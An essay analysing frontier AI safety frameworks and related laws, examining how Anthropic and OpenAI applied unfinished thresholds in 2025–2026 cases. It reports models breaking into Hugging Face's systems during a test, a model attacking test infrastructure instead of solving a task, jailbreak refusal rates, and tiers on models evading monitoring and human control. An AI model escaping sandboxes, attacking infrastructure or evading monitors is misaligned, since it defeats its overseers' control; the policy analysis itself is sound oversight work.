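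A crude rule could also be expensive if it kept delaying harmless models. But one biased decision would cost far more than not writing a rule saves, so a standard is better for rare, poorly understood cases only if someone independent applies it. In this example, even a panel that charged $10 million per model would be worth paying for. In law, courts apply the standard and publish their reasoning, so people gradually learn what "unreasonable" means. Under most frameworks, a developer's own executives apply the standard, and the public sees only part of their reasoning.

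Independent reviewers are hard to find. Karnofsky calls outside review high-stakes because Anthropic can't easily argue in public about confidential details, so it could do little about an unfair verdict. Many of its employees also have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. Williams and Freund accept that there may be no well-established reviewers, but think Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them. Until then, they write, the company will be grading its own work.

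### Deadlines, owners and defaults

A company can limit its own discretion even before it has found an independent judge. Suppose Larkfield has no good test for whether a model could copy itself to outside servers and resist shutdown. It could promise to develop one "as the science matures". Or it could write:

> The head of testing will publish a test by 1 March. Until then, any model that copies itself to an outside server in even one of 20 trials counts as having crossed the threshold.

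In the second version, Larkfield would be just as open about its ignorance, but outsiders would know who owes them an answer, when it is due and what default applies in the meantime. The default matters most because without it, Larkfield could benefit from missing its deadline, as it would have no threshold to obey. A cautious default would give Larkfield a reason to finish the test. Kasirzadeh warned in 2024 that the lack of concrete definitions for ASL-4 and beyond could turn safety standards into "a moving target", with measures postponed to deal with vague future threats.

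The five explanations justify different forms of deferral.

| Reason for leaving something open | What it can justify |
|---|---|
| Tests are immature | Deferring the final test to a set date, while treating doubtful models as past the threshold |
| Controls date quickly | Leaving the choice of safeguards open, with a fixed result and regular reviews |
| One company's caution may not lower total risk | A condition with defined terms, and a default for when the company can't tell what rivals are doing |
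| Precise promises create exposure | A modest promise that lasts until a set date, when a named executive must renew it or explain why not |
| Open terms preserve commercial options | Nothing that the public has a reason to accept |

Only a developer that postpones a decision for commercial reasons needs to avoid setting a deadline, naming someone responsible or choosing a default, because each would limit the freedom the company wants to keep. When all three are missing, outsiders have some reason to suspect a commercial motive, although a busy team that never got round to the question would leave the same gap.

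A default can also be too severe. If missing a deadline meant halting development for years, staff would face the kind of pressure Karnofsky describes and might declare a poor test finished. He found that goals worked best when they were ambitious but achievable. Instead of a long halt, Larkfield could restrict a doubtful model to vetted customers or wait a few weeks for an outside review. These steps would not be enough if the model turned out to be very dangerous, but they would give the company time to find out.

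### Is a provisional threshold better than none?

A company without a good threshold could publish its best guess and revise it openly. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defense of such policies, argues that they offer a clear path to improving policy step by step, but that voluntary action is not enough. The Frontier Model Forum warns that without thresholds set in advance, developers may make more ad hoc decisions about safety measures, making it harder to weigh benefits against risks.

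Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it raises the share of students who can complete a laboratory procedure from 10% to 30%. A year later, researchers show that the procedure is the easy part of making a weapon, so the developer switches to a harder one. Biologists can compare the two versions and object to either. If the developer had only written that a model must not give "significant help", it could have made the same change without anyone noticing.

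Setting a numerical threshold early can do harm, however. The Federation of American Scientists wanted developers to quantify their thresholds as far as possible, but recognized that staff might check models against obsolete criteria instead of using their judgment. A provisional threshold therefore needs a review date, and staff need the authority to treat a model as dangerous even when it scores below the threshold.

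People may also punish a company for revising a threshold it always meant to revise, as Karnofsky's experience suggests. He would like them to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is worse. Calling a threshold provisional from the start would help. But outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when a company loosens a threshold, because it usually profits from the change and holds most of the evidence.

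Changing a policy early could reduce that suspicion. Karnofsky did not want to wait until the last possible moment to change Anthropic's policy, because he thought that would send a much worse signal to other developers. A company could go further and apply a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after it announces the change. It might then have to hold one finished model to a threshold it no longer believed in, but it could not loosen the threshold just to release that model.

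## What happened when models reached a part of a framework that was unfinished?

In three cases, developers were interpreting or completing their own rules when they already had a model to apply them to. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard about a week before first applying it to a model. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which safeguards a new coding model needed. In summer 2026, OpenAI had a model at its Critical level before it had finished deciding what that level required.

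### Anthropic's insiders

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, and listed the kinds of attacker it had in mind. People could still disagree about how the list applied to technical staff with authorized access, as Karnofsky described. Such employees are among the hardest attackers to stop because they need access to do their jobs and know how the defenses work.

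On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

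The timing is open to objection because Anthropic, by changing the wording between 13 May and launch day, made sure that nobody would have to settle whether it would have breached the old version. The security standard did not bind the company until it activated ASL-3, so it was not in breach on 13 May, whatever its engineers could have copied. It would have been in breach on launch day if the old wording covered those engineers and its defenses could not stop them.

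The change also has a reasonable defense. Anthropic was adopting expensive safeguards without proof that it needed them. If it had first needed to protect against every insider, it might have persuaded itself that ASL-3 could wait. The exclusion concerned theft by a limited group of people and did not weaken the filters against requests for help with weapons. Outsiders can't weigh this defense against the objection without knowing how many employees the exclusion covered and what they could have taken.

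A rule about actions would have been easier to apply than a list of attackers:

> No employee can copy the weights of a protected model without a second person's approval.

An assessor could check this by asking a trusted engineer to try. If Anthropic thought the rule was impractical for some staff, it could have listed their roles and said how many people were exempt. An exception would have attracted little suspicion if Anthropic had written it in October 2024, when it last rewrote the standard, but even a sensible exception looks like a way to get the model released when it is written in the week before a launch.

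### "In conjunction with"

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which was the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires models at this level to have security controls and, before external release, safeguards against misuse. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also requires safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself acts against the company's intentions. AI Lab Watch had noticed in 2025 that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger misalignment safeguards.

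OpenAI lists these requirements in a table with separate columns for capabilities, risks and safeguards. The disputed phrase is in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could get around sandboxing or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to track all its other risks. The safeguards column contains no such condition.

Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that safety experts claimed in February that OpenAI had failed to put the required misalignment safeguards in place. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, was among those who raised the concern. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

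OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The column heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and the only misalignment risk in that row of the table depends on autonomy. If a model can't act on its own for long, safeguards against that risk may achieve little. OpenAI's list of research categories also links long-range autonomy to misalignment safeguards.

The critics have the better textual argument, though. OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column, such as "before external deployment" for misuse safeguards in biology. If it had wanted to limit the misalignment safeguards to autonomous models, it could have said so in that column, where readers would naturally look for the company's obligations.

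The critics' reading would not have forced OpenAI to build useless safeguards either. The framework lists five claims a developer might use to show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm, and one is that the model can't act autonomously. OpenAI could therefore have made that claim about GPT-5.3-Codex in a Safeguards Report, and its Safety Advisory Group would have had to judge whether the evidence was good enough. On OpenAI's reading, the same claim meant that the requirement didn't apply.

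OpenAI has no agreed test for long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Suppose a model completes day-long hacking exercises in two out of ten attempts. One tester could say it has shown the ability, and another could say it is too unreliable to count. If the safeguards apply only once someone has demonstrated autonomy, they may not apply while testers disagree.

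A model can reach High by automating cyber operations from end to end against reasonably hardened targets, and a model that can do this without direction would seem to have long-range autonomy by definition. A model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, which might take only short bursts of work.

OpenAI could have settled the dispute with a few more words in the safeguards column. It could have required misalignment safeguards "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy", though this would sometimes mean protecting against a model that posed little danger. Or it could have required them "if the model completes at least one in ten of our day-long exercises unaided". OpenAI would need a test for the second version, but staff would know before launch whether the requirement applied.

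### The same clause in July

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. They reportedly worked independently for days. Johnson told Nolan that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were now.

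Even on OpenAI's reading of the clause, misalignment safeguards now seemed to be required. But the requirement covers large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could argue that running a model in a test isn't deploying it. The company had considered its internal coding agents and largest training runs the most dangerous uses. It explained in August that it had not monitored all the other runs in which models used tools.

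By September, OpenAI believed, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but was not using them where the models escaped. The wording of the misalignment requirement was supposed to settle where such safeguards had to apply, and OpenAI had not changed it since the February dispute.

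The incident also raised the question of whether either model had reached Critical. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it had met this description. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it had not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnson thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but he acknowledged that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The phrase might require OpenAI to show that a model could find flaws giving deep control of an operating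 system, as well as less serious ones.

If that phrase is read literally, a model that finds serious flaws in nine of ten well-defended systems but never one of the most severe kind would not meet that part of the definition, even though an attacker could do enormous damage with such a model. It is also unclear whether "many" would cover a model that finds flaws of every kind in three of the systems and none in the other seven.

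OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the classification and promised a technical report. In its August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it confirmed only that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI may have had good evidence that the unreleased model also fell short of Critical, but it did not include that evidence in the announcement.

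The framework did not clearly require OpenAI to classify the unreleased model before the test. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and agents used only internally if they substantially extend the capability frontier. For models still in development, OpenAI selects a version to assess when its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk. A rule that depends on forecasts protects least when a company underestimates a model, as OpenAI had done here.

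### Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, but it had no Critical models and said in the framework that it expected to update the document "before reaching such a level with any model".

Astra was the first model to reach an unfinished part of a framework. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. Astra was not one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face. Over the next few weeks, OpenAI tightened its controls, continued some work on Astra, and then confirmed the Critical designation.

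| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment of Astra | Development |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI pauses internal activities that do not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Some training and evaluation continues, many other workloads and the largest planned training run are on hold |
| 28 August | No new announcement | OpenAI restarts the large training run |
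| 1 September | Critical | OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient for release |

Axios reported that OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development, but the framework uses the word "halt". Whether this is a breach depends on when the duty to halt began.

If it began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI never had to halt, because it considered its safeguards ready by then. If it began on 7 August, all development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. Some work continued, so OpenAI would have complied only if the controls it announced that day already amounted to such a standard, and it had not published one. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks, so at least some of them were still unfinished.

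Under the first interpretation, a developer could avoid ever halting by waiting to designate a model until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI did not hide its suspicions about Astra, and it may have needed the three weeks to run more tests. But a company that wanted to keep training could deliberately use the same gap.

The second interpretation also has a weakness. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it doesn't clearly apply the halt to them. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards. A separate provision, which requires safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk during development, would oblige the company to put them in place.

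OpenAI supplied many of the missing details afterwards.

| Question | 2025 framework | Specified from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How isolated must training be? | Left to a future Critical standard | Strictest isolation for Astra and other cyber workloads, designed so that one compromise alone does not open a way to the internet |
| Which uses must OpenAI monitor? | Left to a future Critical standard | All uses of Astra with tools |
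| Who may use the most dangerous abilities? | Whoever can have access without leaving too much risk | At first a small group of testers, then more users through a program for defenders |
| What evidence must exist before training continues? | No specific document for each training run | Structured safety documentation, proposed in September as a general requirement |

These measures are much more informative than a promise to meet a Critical standard. An outside assessor could check whether monitoring covers every use of Astra with tools. But within the same few weeks, while preparing to release the model, OpenAI decided both what the standard required and whether it had met it.

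The test results show why the order matters. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Both are large improvements, but OpenAI had not published a score that a Critical model had to reach.

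A refusal rate of 91.5% can sound high or low. If an attacker made ten such attempts and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

> 1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

If the model doesn't refuse, classifiers may still block the answer, and OpenAI can restrict a suspicious account. The result might therefore be good enough, but readers would have more reason to think so if OpenAI had set a pass mark for the combined system before it knew Astra's score.

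OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical based on benchmarks and on expert-led tests in which the model found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It did not publish a count of systems that would qualify as "many" or go through the severity levels one by one. The company evidently applied the definition broadly, with some common sense. If it had done the same in July, Calvin and Johnson might have had a stronger case about the unreleased model.

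A single sentence in the 2025 framework could have prevented most of this argument:

> If we cannot rule out that a model is Critical, we will stop developing it until we have published the standard its safeguards must meet.

OpenAI would then have had to stop work on Astra on 7 August, whatever "of all severity levels" means. The halt might have lasted only 11 days, because OpenAI published a fairly detailed list of new requirements on 18 August that could have served as an interim standard. Safety research on the model might have needed an exception, since OpenAI was giving that work priority in the move to the more secure environments.

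### Is there a new framework?

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August and said the new text would cover training as well as deployment. It planned to involve outside organizations but gave no date. Most of the existing document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In July, according to Constantin, OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework, and described the move as streamlining.

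On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

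The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the initial guidelines. Under these, developers should track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set levels at which this recognition would block further progress. They should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, and a monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically before it does harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

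OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, but it does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by the start of December, three months after it designated Astra. The April 2025 text, which leaves the Critical standard unspecified, still seems to be in force.

OpenAI's practice is probably stricter now than its published policy. That is better than the reverse, but outsiders can't easily hold a company to requirements scattered across blog posts, some describing current rules and others only plans. The common limits OpenAI proposed on 30 November would require safeguards first, but with Astra, the company had worked out many of the safeguards after seeing what the model could do.

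### Safeguards before proof

Uncertainty can also make developers more careful. Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that it was dangerous. In June 2025, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards and testing as its models approached the High level in biology. The following month, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, which could use websites and carry out tasks for users, as High in biology. OpenAI also acted on Astra more than three weeks before it was sure of the model's level.

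In these cases the companies applied safeguards while they were still unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. The Preparedness Framework encourages this but commits OpenAI to less. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI undertakes to start work on safeguards before it makes a formal determination.

How far a company goes is likely to depend on the price. Suppose Larkfield would cause an expected $500 million of harm by releasing a dangerous model without protection. Extra filters would cost $20 million and prevent the harm, while halting development would prevent it at a cost of $300 million. A precaution is worth taking if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds its cost divided by the harm it prevents:

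> filters: 20 ÷ 500 = 4%
>
> halt: 300 ÷ 500 = 60%

If Larkfield thinks the model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, it should add the filters but keep developing the model. This may explain why precautionary designations have been common at levels that require filters and better security, and why OpenAI slowed work on Astra instead of stopping it.

But the harm from a Critical model could be far greater. If it were $100 billion, a halt costing $300 million would be worthwhile even if the probability of that harm were just 0.3%. The public therefore needs the most caution at Critical, where caution also costs the developer the most. A company that would bear only a small part of the harm might still choose not to halt, so an explicit rule is more valuable at Critical than at High.

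A developer's duties can also be unclear when it treats a model as dangerous without deciding that it is. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but didn't accept every safeguard that critics thought the level required. A company that makes a precautionary designation could state that all the level's duties apply, or list the ones that don't and explain why. Otherwise it may get credit for caution while choosing which parts of the standard to follow.

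Once a company has put precautionary safeguards in place, it may also have less reason to pay for a long laboratory study that might only confirm they are needed. Anthropic did support such a study and still didn't know afterwards how dangerous its models were. This uncertainty is tolerable if the safeguards are adequate, but the company will face it again when it makes the same decision about a more capable model.

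### What more access would have settled

OpenAI's public disclosures cover major deployments, so outsiders learn little from them about a model that the company uses only internally. The misalignment safeguards in the February dispute concern internal use. Employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on a model and report possible violations.

The assessors who began work at OpenAI in November will see more. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can receive model versions, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, is sending six people for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use and whether anyone would detect the reasoning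 behind such an attempt.

OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot redact information merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

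thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Greater access would help with some of the disputes. An assessor inside Anthropic in May 2025 could have found out whether a trusted engineer was able to copy the weights. One inside OpenAI in February 2026 could have tested how long GPT-5.3-Codex was able to work without direction.

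But that assessor could not have established whether "in conjunction with" limited OpenAI's duties, because both sides could have agreed on every fact about the model and still read the table differently. The dispute over Astra is also about interpretation, since OpenAI disclosed that some development continued after 7 August, and people still disagree about whether its own rule allowed this. An assessor could settle such questions only if OpenAI authorized it to interpret the framework as well as inspect the evidence.

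These disputes became public partly because Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its policy, and OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day. A developer that disclosed neither its policy changes nor its doubts could change a rule just before a launch without anyone noticing, so the public record probably understates how often frameworks fail to settle a decision. It also omits cases in which clear wording did settle a decision, since nobody had reason to write about them.

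There is even less evidence on whether companies loosen their rules at the last minute. Only one of these decisions, Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, relaxed a written requirement shortly before a launch. In February, OpenAI left its text unchanged and defended a narrow reading of it. In the summer, it added requirements for Astra, and the main complaint about them is that they came late.

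## Do laws and shared standards supply what the frameworks leave open?

Outside assessors can inspect a developer's models, but they usually can't rule on what its framework means. A court can do so if there is a law for it to enforce. California, New York and the European Union now have laws on frontier models, which mostly require developers to have a framework and follow it. The developers still choose the capability thresholds and decide how much risk is acceptable.

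### California's definition of a catastrophe

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

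These figures are far lower than the ones in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which start at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They also mean that if a model gave terrorists expert help with a nerve agent that killed 5,000 people, that would be a catastrophe under California law, whereas Anthropic's "plain meaning" leaves the case unclear.

The harm must also come from a model that gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This excludes a manipulated election. It might also exclude a cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage if a hacker directed the model step by step, although the same attack by a model acting alone would count.

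The law requires developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, how they apply safeguards, and how they decide whether those safeguards are adequate. It doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to act. A developer that described its thresholds only in qualitative terms would probably comply.

### When a developer breaks its own framework

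A large developer that fails to follow its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same penalty applies if the developer fails to publish a framework, makes materially false statements about its risks, or doesn't report a serious safety incident. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1 million every eight minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major model. A lawsuit could do the company much more harm by reducing trust and taking up managers' time. It would also allow a court to settle disputes such as the one over "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's framework.

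But the law penalizes developers for breaking their promises and doesn't require those promises to be ambitious. Suppose Larkfield has promised that fewer than one in a thousand attacks on its safeguards will succeed, and it launches a model after three in a thousand test attacks succeed. The attorney general would have a simple case. If Larkfield had promised only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that three in a thousand was too many. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise Larkfield to remove the number, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard that would prevent this.

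Developers can also change their frameworks. California gives them 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Under that rule, a company that narrowed a security standard a week before a launch could wait until about three weeks after the launch to publish the change.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million, and a new state office will oversee developers.

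The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Unreasonable" is as vague as anything in the voluntary frameworks, but a court, rather than the company's executives, would have applied it. The final law follows California's approach instead.

Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the binding duties in the EU AI Act. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but must then satisfy the act another way. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. This requirement fills some gaps in the voluntary frameworks, since Anthropic's policy has no threshold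 for cyberattacks and OpenAI dropped its threshold for manipulation.

The code leaves each developer to set and justify its own thresholds for acceptable risk, as the Future of Life Institute's summary shows. A regulator can reject a poor justification, but the code contains no figure to judge it against.

The EU has stronger powers than California once a model is on the market. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider for refusing.

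### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

Auditors need a standard to audit against, and Sam Altman's description of the accord as an agreement to establish standards and best practices suggests that the companies still have to write them. Amodei credits the accord with advocating industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he also argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

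| Instrument | What it fixes | What developers still decide | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Size and causes of a catastrophe, duty to follow the published framework | Thresholds, tests, acceptable risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72-hour incident reports, state oversight office | Thresholds, tests, acceptable risk | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
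| EU code and AI Act | Four kinds of risk to assess | Thresholds, safety margins, acceptable risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, withdrawal of the model |
| White House accord | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | Standards for the controls to meet | None in law |

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of the company's Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties under the Californian and European requirements. The two documents differ in several ways that affect decisions.

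| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | High and Critical | Tier 1, then Tiers 2 and 3, worded much like High and Critical |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for AI self-improvement, research categories for autonomy and sandbagging | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement |
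| Condition for release | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | Residual risk within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins" |
| At the highest level | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | No specific halt |

The tiers for loss of control are the most important addition. A model reaches Tier 2 if it performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it surpasses the best human experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether the model is evading human control.

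In April 2025, OpenAI had no thresholds for sandbagging or for undermining safeguards because it considered the research immature. Thirteen months later, when it had laws to comply with, it published provisional tiers describing a model's ability to deceive. This weakens the case for waiting until the science is ready before setting thresholds, although OpenAI warns that the tiers may change substantially.

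The new tiers are still hard to test. If monitoring finds no evasion, the model may not be trying to evade it, or may be evading it too well to be caught. Testers could train a copy of the model to hide its reasoning and see whether monitors catch it, but OpenAI doesn't commit to that test. OpenAI also attaches no specific safeguard to either tier.

OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification. Larkfield might write, for example, that its justification fails if anyone finds a jailbreak that works in more than 1% of attempts. If published, such a condition would let outsiders tell when a decision needed revisiting, but OpenAI doesn't specifically promise to publish the conditions.

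The other acceptance criteria add little precision. OpenAI doesn't quantify "acceptable levels" or "appropriate safety margins". Its one example of caution is how it treats models near a threshold, which doesn't show how much risk it accepts once safeguards are in place.

OpenAI has designated its governance framework as the one SB 53 requires, but the duty to halt development of a Critical model appears only in the Preparedness Framework. If California's attorney general thought OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra in August, the state would first have to argue that the law covers the Preparedness Framework. It could point out that OpenAI says its practices are set out in the two documents together, or argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages risk.

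OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework reflects evolving practices that may go beyond what the law requires. This is a sensible reason to have two documents, because a company might not try a strict new rule if every failure to follow it could lead to a fine. But it leaves OpenAI's strictest promise in the document that is harder to enforce.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It covers weapons, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control and cyberattacks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

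Nathan Calvin of Encode AI criticized Anthropic for being the first company to create a "weaker" alternative to its main policy. thezvi quotes him as saying that the alternative contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticisms of Anthropic and, according to thezvi, defended both the compliance framework and the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility.

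Internal use matters a great deal at Anthropic because that is how models speed up the development of their successors. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state summaries of their assessments, but it doesn't require them to set a limit. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could respond however it liked to crossing its threshold for automated research in November without breaking a promise that California can enforce.

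Amodei's defense works better for methods than for results. Every few months, Anthropic may well need to change how it monitors its internal models. It could still make a binding promise to monitor them whenever they work on their successors, without specifying the method.

### OpenAI's proposal

Under the shared limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November, companies would need sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) because, it says, models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's step-by-step reasoning as one possible milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes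 Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The limits are also supposed to change as confidence in safety methods increases, but OpenAI doesn't say whose confidence would count. It accepts that applying the standards will require some judgment.

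OpenAI wants common standards because companies now make major safety decisions without knowing whether their rivals follow comparable rules. That explains why it wouldn't want to observe a strict limit alone. But it could have proposed a figure and promised to respect it once, say, two named competitors agreed to do the same. Outsiders could then have debated whether the figure was too high, and the competitors could have accepted or refused a specific proposal.

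### Can laboratories compare perplexity?

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as the common measure and published OpenAI's scores as a first step. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, and lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for when models began consistently resolving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

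Laboratories can compare their scores directly if they divide text in the same way and use the same test data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, reporting that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819. That is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft could make the comparison because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, and OpenAI let it use the test set. Suleyman called that access a special case.

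For other companies, Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte, which divides the model's total prediction error by the length of the text. Without this correction, a limit could even stop the wrong model. Suppose two models read the same 1,000-byte passage:

| | Pieces | Log-perplexity per piece | Total | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.289 |
| Model B | 200 | 0.95 | 190 | 0.274 |

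Model A scores better per piece, but Model B predicts the passage better. A limit of 0.85 per piece would stop Model A but not Model B.

Bits per byte wouldn't solve the problem of test data. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of training. A rival that trained on less code would probably get a worse score even if its model was just as capable in other fields. If OpenAI published the snapshot, companies might train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their scores would improve without their models getting better. An independent body would have to hold the test data and run the tests.

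Even perfectly comparable scores could miss large gains. thezvi noted little difference in score between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A 2023 industry agreement not to go much below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

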